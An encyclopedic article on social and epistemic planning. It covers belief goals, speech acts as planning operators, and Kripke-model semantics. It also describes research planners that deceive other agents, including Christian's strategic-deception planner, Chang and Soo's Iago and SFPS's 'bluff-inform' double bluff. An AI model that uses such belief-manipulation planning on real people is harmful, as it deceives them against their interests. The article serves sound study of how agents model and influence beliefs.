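# Social planning: how agents plan to change what others believe

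## What social planning is

Social planning is a kind of automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead to a goal. An ordinary planner works out how to change the physical world, for example by driving to a depot and loading a crate. A social planner also works out how to change what other agents believe, usually because their beliefs guide what they do next. These agents can be people, robots or other programs.

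Suppose Ann has accepted a job abroad. She wants Ben to believe the news, because she needs his help with the move. She doesn't want Cara to believe it yet, and she wants Cara to go on thinking that Ben hasn't heard either, because otherwise Cara will press him for details. All three are in the living room. If Ann just speaks, both of them learn the news. If she takes Ben into the kitchen, Cara won't hear the news, but she will see them leave and may start to wonder why. A better plan is to ask Cara to go out for milk, tell Ben while she is gone, and ask him not to tell her. Ann's goal is to change what Ben believes without changing what Cara believes, rather than to change anything in the physical world. The plan depends on Cara agreeing to go and on Ben keeping quiet.

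### Classical planning and its assumptions

The vocabulary for stating such problems comes from classical planning, which took shape in the 1960s and 1970s. *Efficient Multi-agent Epistemic Planning* (Muise, Belle and colleagues, 2022) defines a classical planning problem by its fluents, initial state, goal and actions. Fluents are facts that actions can change, such as the present being at the post office. A state is the set of fluents that are true at a given moment. Any fluent not in the set counts as false, so the initial state fully describes the starting point. The goal lists only the fluents that must hold at the end. Each action has a precondition, which is the set of fluents that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the fluents it adds or deletes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds, with each action's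 precondition met when its turn comes.

Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, works through a father who has to collect his daughter's birthday present. The initial state is {At(Father, Home), At(Present, PostOffice)}. The goal is At(Father, Home), Has(Father, Present) and Wrapped(Present). The action Go(Father, Home, PostOffice) has the precondition At(Father, Home); it deletes that fact and adds At(Father, PostOffice). To pick up the present, the father must be in the same place as it, and to wrap it, he must have it. He can reach the goal by going to the post office, picking up the present, going home and wrapping it.

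Finding a plan is trivial for one parcel. But if the father has *n* parcels to bring home, each either at the post office or at the house, there are at least $2^n$ states, so thirty parcels give more than a billion. The length of the shortest plan grows only in proportion to *n*. Most research in the field is on heuristics that find the short plan without visiting most of the states.

Actions can also have conditional effects, which fire only in some states. An effect of the form $C \to l$ changes the fluent $l$ if the condition $C$ holds when the agent acts. The next state is

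$$s' = (s \setminus D) \cup A,$$

where $D$ contains the fluents that the firing effects delete and $A$ those that they add. The planner checks every condition against the old state $s$, before anything changes. Ann's announcement needs exactly this device. Her speaking in the living room has the effect At(Cara, LivingRoom) → Heard(Cara, News). With Cara on the sofa the effect fires, and with Cara at the shop it doesn't, though Ann has said the same words both times.

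The planner described so far is the only agent in its world. Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, note that classical planning requires problems to be finite, fully observable, deterministic and static (nothing changes unless the planner changes it). They say these restrictions lasted so long partly because computing power was limited, and partly because researchers didn't understand how a planner should take other agents' actions into account or represent what it doesn't know.

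Ann's situation violates most of the assumptions on the list. She isn't the only actor, because Ben and Cara can act too. She can't observe the whole state, because it includes what Cara believes, and for all Ann knows, her sister told Cara yesterday. The situation can also change before Ann finishes acting, since Cara may come back for her purse halfway through Ann's sentence. Sonenberg, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Social planning for social HRI* (human-robot interaction), point out that other people's choices multiply the contingencies a planner must consider, and make both the search and the plan exponentially larger. If Ben and Cara can each do one of three things after each of Ann's moves, then four moves allow $9^4 = 6{,}561$ courses of events.

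### Goals about what others believe

Bolander's father also wants the present to be a surprise, which the description above leaves out. The goal therefore gains a fourth part, that the daughter does not know her father has the present. The parcel, the post office and the four actions are the same as before, but the old plan may now fail because the daughter could be in the hall when he walks in with the present. The fluents of the original problem describe only where things are and who holds them, so they cannot represent what the daughter knows.

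Once beliefs can appear in a goal, it helps to separate four kinds of goal. Ann could have all of them at once.

| Kind of goal | Ann's example | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| World fact | Her signed contract is in the post | Posted(Contract) |
| Belief | Ben believes she is leaving | Believes(Ben, Leaving) |
| Absence of belief | Cara does not believe she is leaving | not Believes(Cara, Leaving) |
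| Belief about a belief | Cara believes that Ben does not believe it | Believes(Cara, not Believes(Ben, Leaving)) |

The position of "not" changes what a belief statement means. "Cara does not believe that Ann is leaving" is true if Cara is convinced that Ann is staying, but also if she has never thought about it. "Cara believes that Ann is not leaving" is true only in the first case. *Social Planning* (Pearce, Meadows and colleagues, 2014) therefore represents real ignorance of a proposition as believing neither it nor its negation. The same distinction applies to beliefs about what others know. If Ann only needed Cara not to believe that Ben knows, Cara could be unsure and might well ask him. The goal in the table is stronger because it requires Cara to believe, wrongly, that Ben does not know.

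Ann's two goals about Cara also work differently from the others inside a planner. Both already hold before Ann does anything, so no action has to achieve them. Instead, they rule out plans, such as speaking up in the living room, that would achieve the goal about Ben but violate them.

Ann's last goal also shows why these planners often work with belief instead of knowledge. What someone knows must be true, so after Ben has heard the news, Cara can believe that he hasn't but cannot *know* it. The father's goal doesn't require anyone to hold a false belief, so Bolander can state it in terms of knowledge. In *Planning Over Multi-Agent Epistemic States*, Muise, Belle and colleagues (2015) pose a goal very close to Ann's, which they call misconception. One agent believes another's secret, while the owner of the secret believes that the first agent doesn't. Their test problem, Grapevine, has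 two rooms. Everyone sees who moves between them, but only those in the room hear a secret when someone shares it. Ann's version adds a bystander, who is deceived instead of the secret's owner.

Nesting of this kind is common in ordinary gossip. Muise and colleagues (2022) describe Larry, who has just learned that his daughter Nancy has a promotion and looks forward to telling Moe. Moe has already heard. Larry believes that Moe is unaware, while Moe assumes that Larry knows about the promotion but doesn't know that Moe has heard. Both men are right about the promotion, but Larry is wrong about what Moe knows, so he plans to go to the diner and break the news. Exact reasoning about beliefs like these needs a logic with operators for "Larry believes that", which researchers usually interpret using sets of possible worlds.

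### Theory of mind as a tool for acting

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others. Psychologists have mostly tested it as a means of prediction. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022), in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, think this misses half of its use, which is planning how to change what others think and do. In their example, Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck and wrongly believes it is in the north lot. His friend Grace can predict where he'll go without modelling his mind, from the rule that he goes to wherever he last saw the truck. To send him to the south lot, she needs to know what causes his choice. Suppose Harold uses the south door only on days when the truck is in the south lot. Grace could then predict his destination very well from the door he takes, but urging him through the south door would achieve nothing, because he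 would walk out and turn north. His belief about where the truck is does cause his choice, so she tells him to look out of the south window.

In a harder version, Grace wants Harold to find the truck without tipping off their officemate Luke. She falsely announces that there are free T-shirts in the south lot. Both men believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so only he goes and finds the truck. Ann could do something similar if she knew of an errand that would appeal to Cara but bore Ben.

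Ho and colleagues conclude that planning demands more of a theory of mind than prediction does. A predictor can start from what it sees and run the model forward. A planner such as Grace has to search a huge set of things she might say or do for the few that would bring about an otherwise unlikely event, and then compare them. Their account of what theory of mind is good for is persuasive, since a rule of thumb about Harold's habits can't generate the T-shirt lie. It is much less clear how often people plan this way. Ho and colleagues accept that habit accounts for much of what people do to influence one another, and they list as an open question how an experimenter could tell habit from planning when someone's attempt at influence succeeds. Brain imaging studies find that some regions are active both when people interpret a character's beliefs and when they choose words or clues with another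 person's thoughts in mind. But those experiments offer participants only a narrow range of actions, so they leave out the search that is supposed to make planning hard.

### The term and its relation to epistemic planning

In social planning, as Pearce and colleagues defined it in 2014, an agent tries to achieve its own goals by altering the mental states of others. This sense is narrower and more individual than that of *Social plans*, a 1992 paper by Rao, Georgeff and Sonenberg on collaborative planning, where agents form a joint plan and typically share the goal. Pearce and colleagues characterise the task by three features. First, two or more agents share a physical setting, and the beliefs and goals of one of them, the primary agent, guide the planning. Second, the planner knows what physical actions do to the world and what social actions, such as telling someone something, do to minds.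 Third, every agent can draw on that knowledge, so the primary agent has to take into account that the others reason as it does.

Social planning differs from several related tasks. Game-playing programs usually search through moves and countermoves with a much simpler model of the opponent's mind than social planning uses. Plan recognition works in the opposite direction, inferring goals from behaviour. Dialogue researchers have long modelled how utterances affect a listener's mental state, but mostly for speakers and listeners who want the same thing.

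Sonenberg, a co-author of the 1992 paper, took up the term again in 2016 with colleagues who wanted robots and software to work alongside people. They use it for planning in which an agent keeps an explicit model of the agents around it, including their beliefs, goals, intentions and likely behaviour, and uses that model to choose what to do. This definition is broader than the one from 2014 because it includes planners that take someone's beliefs into account without trying to change them.

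A self-driving car shows the difference. Flooding has closed a road on its route. Finding another way is ordinary planning, but the passengers will notice the unfamiliar road, and the car should tell them why they are on it. Its goal is for the passengers to believe that the usual road is closed. This goal has the same form as Ann's goal about Ben, and it involves no deception. On the trip home the car takes the same detour. The passengers already know about the flood, so the goal is already met and the best plan contains no announcement. Under the 2014 definition the return trip hardly counts as social planning, since the car changes nobody's mental state. Under the broader definition it does count, which seems better because the car uses the same model of the passengers to decide to stay silent as it used to decide to make the announcement. Staying silent is also useful, because people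 who work with machines are easily overloaded with messages they don't need.

Bolander and Andersen introduced the name epistemic planning in 2011 for planning that uses the logic of knowledge, including knowledge about other agents' knowledge. A 2017 seminar at Dagstuhl, the German computer science centre, defined it as planning with epistemic states, actions and goals. Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, described it as classical planning extended with the beliefs and knowledge of several agents, so that it can represent coordination, communication and secrecy. Social planning draws on this field for its logic, and the two overlap. Bolander's 2020 tutorial *Epistemic Planning* summed up epistemic planning as automated planning plus theory-of-mind reasoning, which would describe social planning nearly as well.

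Social planning is most usefully distinguished from other planning by how it treats other agents' goals and choices. The epistemic planner of Muise and colleagues (2022) plans from a single agent's viewpoint and can represent Cara's beliefs about Ben's beliefs, but it assumes control over what all the other agents do. Given Ann's problem, it could include "Cara goes to the shop" as a step. That assumption is reasonable for a team of robots under one command, but for Ann it is what Pearce and colleagues call wishful thinking. They argue that if a planner ignores the other agents' goals, those agents become extensions of the primary agent's will and there is nothing left to manipulate. Their planner, SFPS, therefore attaches to each step by another agent the goal that leads that agent to take it. Sonenberg and colleagues approach the same problem through non-deterministic planning, where an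 action can have several possible outcomes, and take other agents' actions into account when planning.

Ann's plan must then include a reason for Cara to agree to her request for milk. Cara will go if she wants to do Ann a favour, or if she wants milk herself and believes there is none. If she has no such reason, Ann has to give her one, perhaps by remarking that the carton is empty. The remark is another action in the plan, meant to change another of Cara's beliefs, and Ann needs it only because Cara can refuse to go.

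## A planner that changes beliefs to get others to act

### Speech as an action

When Ann remarks that the milk carton is empty, she changes what Cara believes, much as she would change where a box is by carrying it. The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in 1962 that people who say something are also doing something, such as requesting, warning or promising. Cohen and Perrault (1979) applied this idea to automated planning in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*. They described requesting and informing as operators, which are a planner's general descriptions of types of action. Each had preconditions and effects, as driving and loading do. A planner could then put "ask John to leave" and "lock the door" into the same plan.

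In the planner, speech has modest effects. A request makes the hearer believe that the speaker wants something done. A separate step, CAUSE-TO-WANT, has to make the hearer want to do it, so Cara can understand Ann perfectly and still stay on the sofa. Similarly, informing makes the hearer believe that the speaker believes the statement, and another step, CONVINCE, makes the hearer believe it too.

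A planner has a reason to speak because each operator also has a "want" precondition, which requires whoever performs an action to want to perform it. The planner's own actions meet this condition automatically, but another agent's may not. In Cohen and Perrault's example, the planner wants John to leave the room. John is able to leave, but the planner doesn't believe that he wants to, so it works backwards. He would want to leave if he believed that the planner wanted him to, and he would believe that if the planner asked him. If the planner already believed that John wanted to leave, the plan would contain no request.

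Cohen and Perrault acknowledge that CAUSE-TO-WANT and CONVINCE succeed much too easily. With CAUSE-TO-WANT, John has only to learn what the planner wants in order to want it himself. They note in a footnote that, with CONVINCE, a speaker who sees that the hearer has accepted his lie can come to believe it too, because the hearer does. They also point out that a liar needs three layers of belief, since he believes that the hearer believes that the liar believes the false statement. A hearer who sees through the lie needs a fourth.

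A year later, Perrault and Allen looked at the same exchange from the hearer's side in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*. "Do you know when the train leaves?" may be a real yes-or-no question from a parent dropping a child at the station, but it is a request for the time when a traveller asks it at the information desk. The clerk can work this out with rules that reason backwards from actions to goals, such as the rule that someone who wants to perform an action plausibly wants its effects. The traveller wants to know whether the clerk knows the time, plausibly because she wants the clerk to tell her. A program that simulated a railway information clerk could interpret such sentences. The account relies on a cooperative hearer, who takes on the speaker's goal once he has recognised it. A railway clerk fits this description, but Cara need not adopt Ann's goals, and Ann is hiding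 one of them from her.

Researchers who wrote programs to generate stories had to drop the assumption of cooperation, because characters in stories lie and scheme. Christian's 2004 master's thesis under R. Michael Young, *Strategic Deception in Agents*, describes a planner that gets a target to serve the deceiver's goals while the target pursues her own. In Ann's trick with the milk, Cara wants milk in her coffee, and Ann wants her out of the house. Christian's planner would look for a plan that achieves both, such as Cara walking to the shop, and would then choose statements, true or false, that lead Cara to form that plan herself. Next it would look for competing plans that satisfy Cara at least as well but don't get her out of the house. Cara could take milk from the fridge, so Ann says that the carton is empty. She could also borrow some from the neighbours, so Ann adds that they are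 away. The planner also checks that the target won't discover a lie too early, which here means that Cara mustn't open the fridge before she leaves. It assumes that the target believes what she hears.

In 2008, Chang and Soo's *Simulation-Based Story Generation with a Theory of Mind* let story characters plan to get others to act by changing their beliefs. Chang and Soo define a social plan as one that includes other agents' actions, and require the performer of each action to want at least one of its effects. Their test case is a simplified *Othello* in which every character follows a few rules of motivation. Greed makes them pick up precious things, obedience makes them fetch what a loved one asks for, and curiosity takes them where a friend invites them. Iago, the only character who plans to influence others, knows these rules. In his 14-step plan, his wife Emilia steals a handkerchief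 that Othello gave to Desdemona. Iago drops it where Cassio will pick it up and invites Othello to visit. Othello sees his gift in Cassio's hands, concludes that Desdemona loves Cassio, and kills them both.

The plan came out this way only after some corrections. At first the goal didn't require that Othello have no wish to kill Iago, so Iago visited Othello with the handkerchief in his hand, which made Othello want to kill Iago as well. When Chang and Soo added a rule that let any character ask for another's death, Iago could achieve his original aim by asking Othello to kill Desdemona. A planner produces an intricate scheme only when its model of the other agents rules out simpler ones. Chang and Soo also had to decide what Iago does if someone fails to play their part. He goes to where the action should happen, waits for a while, and then treats the plan as a failure. They note that he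 would do better to work out which of his assumptions about the others was wrong.

### How SFPS builds a social plan

SFPS, the Social Flexible Problem Solver that Pearce and colleagues built in 2014, is a more general planner of the same kind. They tested it on short Aesop-style fables with a crow as the primary agent. The planner's working memory contains only the crow's beliefs. For example, has(crow, apple) means that the crow believes it has the apple, and belief(sheep, value(jewel, low)) means that the crow believes the sheep thinks the jewel is nearly worthless. Goals work the same way, so goal(sheep, has(sheep, apple)) means that the crow believes the sheep wants to have the apple. Beliefs and goals can also nest inside each other, as when a lion wants the sheep to believe that the lion wants an apple.

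SFPS works backwards from the crow's goal. It picks an operator that would achieve something the goal requires, which leaves two problems to solve. The first is to get from the present state to one where the operator's conditions hold, and the second is to get from the state the operator produces to the goal. SFPS splits each of these in the same way until it reaches problems whose goals already hold. It chooses operators partly at random, favouring those that achieve more and have fewer unmet conditions, and tries others when a choice fails.

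Often a condition must be inferred from what is in working memory. SFPS can make such inferences within another agent's beliefs. Suppose the domain has a rule that a place is unsafe for an animal if something that could harm it is there. If the lion believes that the sheep believes the lion could harm the sheep and is in the cave, SFPS adds that the lion believes the sheep thinks the cave is unsafe, even though nobody has told the sheep so. Other rules keep each agent's beliefs consistent, so that a sheep that believes the crow is hungry doesn't also believe that it isn't.

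Social operators sit alongside physical ones such as travelling and eating. The most devious of them is "bluff-inform", in which one agent (the speaker) tells another (the listener) something that the listener already thinks is false. It applies when:

- both are alive and in the same place;
- the listener believes the statement is false, and the speaker believes that the listener believes this;
- the listener does not believe that the speaker thinks the statement false, and the speaker believes that the listener does not believe this.

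Its main effect is that the listener believes the speaker believes the statement. Its side effect is that the speaker believes the listener now believes this. The listener's opinion of the statement itself stays the same, and only his beliefs about the speaker change.

The distinction between main and side effects matters most when another agent performs the action. When SFPS plans for the sheep to do something, it records which of the sheep's goals would lead the sheep to act, and it is more likely to choose an action whose main effect achieves that goal. For example, a fight may injure the attacker, but that is a side effect, and animals don't normally start fights to get hurt.

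### The crow's double bluff

In the fable of the Cunning Crow and the Greedy Sheep, the crow has an apple of medium value and wants the sheep's jewel. The jewel is valuable, but the sheep thinks it is a worthless fake and wants the apple.

| Whose view | Apple | Jewel |
|---|---|---|
| The crow's | medium | high |
| The sheep's | medium | low |
| The crow's, as the sheep imagines it at first | medium | no opinion recorded |
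| The crow's, as the sheep imagines it after the bluff | medium | medium |

SFPS starts from the goal has(crow, jewel) and lists the actions that would achieve it. The sheep could give the crow the jewel, or either animal could propose a trade, honest or dishonest. Most of these options fail. The crow can't propose a trade because it believes that the sheep doesn't think the two objects are equal in value. SFPS eventually tries a dishonest trade that the sheep proposes.

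This operator requires the sheep to believe that what it gives is worth less than what it gets, which SFPS deduces from the sheep's views of the jewel and the apple. The sheep must also believe that the crow thinks the jewel is worth at least as much as the apple, and the apple at least as much as the jewel. These two conditions don't hold yet, because the sheep has no belief about how the crow values the jewel. No operator produces "worth at least as much" directly, so SFPS reasons inside the sheep's beliefs about the crow. The sheep already believes that the crow gives the apple a medium value, so both conditions would follow if it also believed that the crow gave the jewel a medium value.

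The main effect of bluff-inform produces that belief. The crow remarks that the jewel must be of medium value, knowing that the sheep disagrees. The sheep now thinks the crow has overvalued a fake. It hurries to swap the jewel for the apple, believing it is cheating the crow, and the crow gets the jewel. In one line of the published trace, the crow calls the jewel's value "high". This must be a slip, because the sheep would then think the crow valued the jewel and the apple unequally, and the conditions for the trade would fail.

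The double bluff is impressive for a two-step plan, but much of it is built into the operators. The sheep thinks it owns worthless paste and wants an apple, so it would presumably accept a plain offer to swap them. SFPS needs the bluff only because its trade operators require the other party to think the objects are equal. The bluff-inform operator also already contains the idea of saying something the listener will reject in order to seem gullible. SFPS itself works out that this particular misunderstanding about the crow would make the sheep propose the trade.

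### Results on the eight fables

Pearce and colleagues wrote two fables for each of four levels of sophistication and ran SFPS 50 times on each. They stopped a run after 10,000 cycles. They counted a plan as plausible if every agent other than the crow chose its actions for their main effects.

| Level | Example | Plausible plan | Implausible plan | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic social interaction | The crow takes an apple to a hungry deer, who eats it | 75 | 25 | 0 |
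| Capitalising on false beliefs | The crow trades pebbles to a sheep that overvalues them | 78 | 22 | 0 |
| Deceiving others | The crow convinces a cheetah that a lion has insulted it, so that the cheetah attacks the lion | 68 | 29 | 3 |
| Encouraging false beliefs about the crow's own beliefs | The double bluff | 86 | 10 | 4 |

SFPS found a plan in 393 of the 400 runs, slightly over 98%, though Pearce and colleagues report 97%. The plans had two to six steps, and other agents carried out 38% of the steps. In 22% of the runs that produced a plan, another agent acted for an odd reason. The most deeply nested level had the highest share of plausible plans, but each level had only two fables, so this probably reflects those fables more than the depth of reasoning.

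Pearce and colleagues then removed parts of the planner to see which ones mattered. Without inference inside other agents' beliefs, SFPS found plans in only 193 of 400 runs, and 38 of those plans relied on side effects. Most of the other runs ended early because SFPS had tried every plan it could still form. When they instead barred plans from including other agents' actions, SFPS solved only one of the eight fables. It solved that one in all 50 runs because the crow needed no help. Both results support the claim that these abilities matter for such problems. They don't show how well the planner would handle problems its designers hadn't written, or whether its schemes would work on anyone who didn't follow its rules.

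### Wishful thinking

The implausible plans show how hard it is to stop a planner from assuming that others will do whatever suits it. In one run, a sheep asked a fox to adopt the goal of being injured, so that the fox would start a fight that benefited the crow. Each step followed from the operators, since fighting could injure the fox and so achieve its new goal, but a sensible fox would not have accepted that goal.

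SFPS's bias towards main effects makes such plans less likely but doesn't exclude them, because SFPS chooses its operators by chance. Pearce and colleagues suggest giving every agent default goals, such as staying healthy, and rejecting plans that violate them. This would save the fox, but the planner would still be optimistic. SFPS assumes that it knows what the others want, and that they will take whichever suitable action its plan requires. A sheep that wants an apple might look under a tree instead of trading with the crow. SFPS also assumes that social actions always have their intended effects, so its plans contain no alternative in case the sheep ignores the crow's remark.

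### Other agents' choices as uncertain outcomes

In 2016, Muise, Felli and colleagues proposed a more cautious approach in *Planning for a Single Agent in a Multi-Agent Environment Using FOND*. In fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning, an action can have several possible outcomes, and the planner sees which one occurred after acting. The paper treats whatever the other agents do next as part of the outcome of the planner's action. If Ann asks Cara to fetch milk, Cara may go to the shop, stay on the sofa or send Ben. The solution is a policy that gives an action for each situation that may arise, instead of a fixed sequence of actions. If Cara goes, Ann tells Ben in the living room. If Ben goes, Ann offers to keep him company and tells him on the way. If neither goes, she tries something else.

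In its basic form, this approach assumes nothing about anyone's motives, so the planner must search all 6,561 courses of events that can follow from just four moves by Ann. Muise and colleagues therefore use the other agents' goals to decide which responses to examine first. In noughts and crosses, if the opponent has two in a row and an empty third square, the planner first considers the opponent's winning move, then moves that block the planner's own row, and considers pointless moves only if there is time left. If Ben and Cara each had two plausible responses instead of three possible ones, Ann's four moves would lead to only $4^4 = 256$ courses of events. On both existing and new test problems, modelling the other agents' goals improved the quality of the solutions.

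Being wrong about someone's motives does less harm here than in SFPS, because goals affect the order of the search but don't exclude any response. The policy covers every response if the search finishes, and otherwise misses only those the planner thought unlikely. But no policy can guarantee success if Cara is free to refuse every request and ignore every hint. The method also requires Ann to see what the others have done, and she won't see, for example, a text message from Ben to Cara.

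### Planning from the others' viewpoints

Sometimes the other agents want the same outcome as the planner but don't know what it knows. *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (Engesser, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) deals with this case. For example, Bob wants to borrow a friend's flat while she is away, and she is happy to lend it. She could plan to leave the key under the doormat for Bob to find and use. This plan would work if Bob followed it, but he won't look under the mat because he doesn't know the key is there. The friend can find this flaw by considering the plan from Bob's point of view, and can fix it by phoning him to say where the key is. She needn't tell him to pick it up or unlock the door, because he can work that out himself. This is called implicit coordination, in which the agents never agree on a plan but each can see what to do when the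 time comes.

Engesser and colleagues express the requirement in a single formula. Each action $a$ has an owner $\omega(a)$, the agent who can perform it. Write $K_i\varphi$ for "agent $i$ knows that $\varphi$", and $((a))\varphi$ for "it is possible to perform $a$, and $\varphi$ will hold afterwards". A plan of two actions, $a$ and then $b$, is implicitly coordinated for the goal $\gamma$ if the initial state satisfies

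$$K_{\omega(a)}((a))\,K_{\omega(b)}((b))\,\gamma.$$

The owner of $a$ must know that it is possible and that it leads to a state where the owner of $b$ knows that $b$ is possible and will achieve the goal. A longer plan needs one more such layer of knowledge for each further action. Suppose the key is already under the mat. The plan in which Bob just tries to take it fails the test. He would succeed, but as far as he knows the mat may have nothing under it. With the phone call first, the condition becomes

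$$K_{\text{Friend}}((\text{call}))\,K_{\text{Bob}}((\text{take}))\,\text{HasKey(Bob)},$$

and it holds.

An agent can play its part without knowing the whole plan at the start. In another of their examples, agent 1 has a letter for agent 3 but can only hand it to agent 2, and only the person who receives the letter can read the address. Agent 1 knows that handing it over will work, because agent 2 will read the name and pass the letter on. Agent 2 can't know this in advance, since the letter might be for him. He can still prepare a policy of keeping the letter if it has his name on it and passing it on otherwise.

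Engesser and colleagues wrote a planner that finds such plans and policies, and tested it on a card puzzle. Seven cards, numbered 0 to 6, are dealt to three players. Alice and Bob get three each and Eve gets one. Alice and Bob must tell each other their hands in public without letting Eve learn who holds any card but her own. The researchers fixed Alice's hand as 0, 1 and 2, and narrowed the search by requiring Alice to announce five possible hands and Bob then to announce Eve's card. This left 46,376 possible announcements for Alice. After about two hours, the planner found a solution in which Alice says her hand is 012, 034, 156, 236 or 245. Suppose Eve holds the 3, so Bob has 4, 5 and 6. Every hand on the list except 012 contains at least one of Bob's cards, so he knows Alice's hand. Eve can rule out only 034 and 236. Each of the other six cards is in at least one of the three remaining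 hands but not in all of them, so she can't tell who holds any of them. Bob can then safely announce that Eve has the 3. The planner solved letter-passing problems much faster, in about five seconds on average with 50 agents.

The agents in these problems share a goal and can reason about each other as well as they reason about themselves, but they can still fail to reach it. *Better Eager Than Lazy?* (Bolander, Engesser and colleagues, 2018) describes two agents, either of whom could achieve their shared goal with a single action. If each agent's policy is to let the other do it, nobody acts. Both policies are correct in the sense that following either one would reach the goal. If either agent had been eager, meaning that its policy was to act itself, they would have reached the goal in one step. Implicit coordination doesn't by itself rule out this deadlock, because the agents never agree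 on a plan.

Engesser and Miller (2020), in *Implicit Coordination Using FOND Planning*, combined perspective taking with non-deterministic planning. Before each action, their planner inserts an imaginary one that shifts to the viewpoint of the agent about to act. Its possible outcomes are all the situations that this agent can't tell apart from the current one, and the policy has to succeed in every one. Suppose an agent's task is to tell a colleague whether a door is locked, and it is locked. A planner that can see everything would have the agent announce this. With the shift, the policy must also work if the door is unlocked, so the agent has to check first. The method can use existing techniques for FOND planning, but it applies only to problems where no action leaves anyone less certain than before. Telling Ben the news behind Cara's back would normally break this rule, because she would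 no longer know whether he had heard. These formulations of implicit coordination also represent knowledge rather than belief, so they can't give Cara the false belief that Ann wants her to have.

In *Robot Planning with Mental Models of Co-Present Humans*, Buckingham, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2020) designed a planner for robots around a mix of teammates, competitors and bystanders. The planner uses a model of each person to predict what they will do, without assuming that they share the robot's goals or will cooperate. The researchers tested it with a remotely operated robot that followed the planner's policy among human participants. The robot couldn't perform some of the actions that its goal required, so it had to try to get a person to perform them.

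All of these planners start with some idea of what the other agents are like. In *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, Zhu and Lin consider an agent who has no prior information about the others. At each step she has to choose between acting on what she has learned and finding out more to plan better later. If Cara were a new flatmate, Ann might first ask her for a small favour to see whether she tends to say yes.

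## How modal logic states a goal about belief

Most of these planners need a way to write down what somebody believes. SFPS stores entries such as belief(sheep, value(jewel, low)), and Engesser and colleagues put $K_i$ in front of a statement. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, gives such entries an exact meaning, so a program can check whether a goal holds in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) dates the formal study of this logic to G. H. von Wright's work in 1951. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), Jaakko Hintikka then interpreted it in terms of possible worlds.

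### The language

The logic starts from atoms, which are statements without internal structure, much like a planner's fluents. Let $p$ be "Ann is leaving". Propositional logic combines atoms with $\neg$ ("not") and $\wedge$ ("and"), which are enough to define $\vee$ ("or") and $\to$ ("if ... then"). Epistemic logic adds two operators for each agent $i$: the $K_i$ that Engesser and colleagues use for knowledge, and $B_i$, "agent $i$ believes that". The whole grammar fits on one line:

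$$\varphi ::= p \mid \neg\varphi \mid (\varphi \wedge \varphi) \mid B_i\varphi \mid K_i\varphi$$

Here $\varphi$ stands for any formula, and the bars separate the ways of building one. Operators can nest because the rules also apply to formulas already built with them. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for Ann, Ben and Cara, $B_c B_b p$ means that Cara believes that Ben believes that Ann is leaving. Its modal depth, the largest number of operators nested inside one another, is 2, while $B_b p$ has depth 1 and $p$ has depth 0. The planner in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) uses nearly the same grammar, with $B_i$ and another operator for groups.

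Ann's goal is now a single formula:

$$B_b p \;\wedge\; \neg B_c p \;\wedge\; B_c(\neg B_b p \wedge \neg B_b \neg p)$$

Ben believes the news, Cara doesn't, and Cara believes that Ben has no view either way. The last part is slightly stronger than $B_c \neg B_b p$, which would also be true if Cara thought Ben was convinced that Ann was staying. In that case, she might ask him how he could be so sure.

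### Truth in a model of possible worlds

An agent believes a formula if it is true in every world that the agent considers possible. A Kripke model, named after the logician Saul Kripke, makes this precise with three ingredients:

- a non-empty set $W$ of possible worlds;
- for each agent $i$, a relation $R_i$, usually drawn as arrows, where an arrow from $w$ to $v$ means that in $w$ the agent considers $v$ possible;
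- a valuation $V$, which gives for each atom the set of worlds where it is true.

An epistemic state is a Kripke model with one world marked as the actual one. Write $(M, w) \models \varphi$ for "$\varphi$ is true at world $w$ of model $M$". An atom is true at exactly the worlds that $V$ gives for it, and "not" and "and" work within each world as they do in propositional logic. Only the rule for belief looks beyond the world in question:

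$$(M,w) \models B_i\varphi \quad\text{exactly when}\quad (M,v) \models \varphi \text{ for every } v \text{ with } w R_i v$$

The clause for $K_i$ has the same form. A model that covers both knowledge and belief gives each agent two sets of arrows.

Two worlds are enough to model the situation before Ann does anything. In $w_1$, the actual world, she is leaving, and in $w_2$ she is staying. Ann knows whether she is leaving, so her only arrow from each world leads back to that world. Ben and Cara can't tell the worlds apart, so each of them has arrows from each world to both.

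$B_b p$ is false at $w_1$, because one of Ben's arrows leads to $w_2$, where $p$ is false. Cara has such an arrow too, so $\neg B_c p$ is true. $B_c(\neg B_b p \wedge \neg B_b \neg p)$ is true if Ben believes neither $p$ nor $\neg p$ at every world Cara's arrows reach. Her arrows lead to $w_1$ and $w_2$, and at both Ben considers leaving and staying possible, so the formula is true. Cara therefore believes that Ben has no view, and at this point she is right. Ann's plan has to make $B_b p$ true while keeping the other two formulas true.

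| Part of the goal | Before Ann acts | Ann tells both in the living room | Ann tells Ben while Cara is out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B_b p$ | false | true | true |
| $\neg B_c p$ | true | false | true |
| $B_c(\neg B_b p \wedge \neg B_b \neg p)$ | true | false | true |

If Ann tells both of them, $w_2$ drops out of the model and everyone's only arrow leads from $w_1$ to itself. If she tells Ben alone, we add a third world $u$, which becomes the actual one. Ann is leaving in $u$, as in $w_1$, but Ben has heard the news. Ann and Ben each have only one arrow from $u$, which leads back to $u$. Cara believes nothing has happened, so her arrows from $u$ lead to $w_1$ and $w_2$, where all the old arrows remain.

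The worlds $u$ and $w_1$ contain the same facts and differ only in what Ben believes. Because worlds can differ in this way, a model can need many more worlds than there are combinations of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no fixed, finite number of worlds is enough for every formula about what agents know of each other's knowledge.

One Kripke model holds the beliefs of all the agents, including their beliefs about each other. According to *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026), planners use a single model because it is efficient. A planner can predict what a sequence of actions will do by updating only that model, one action at a time.

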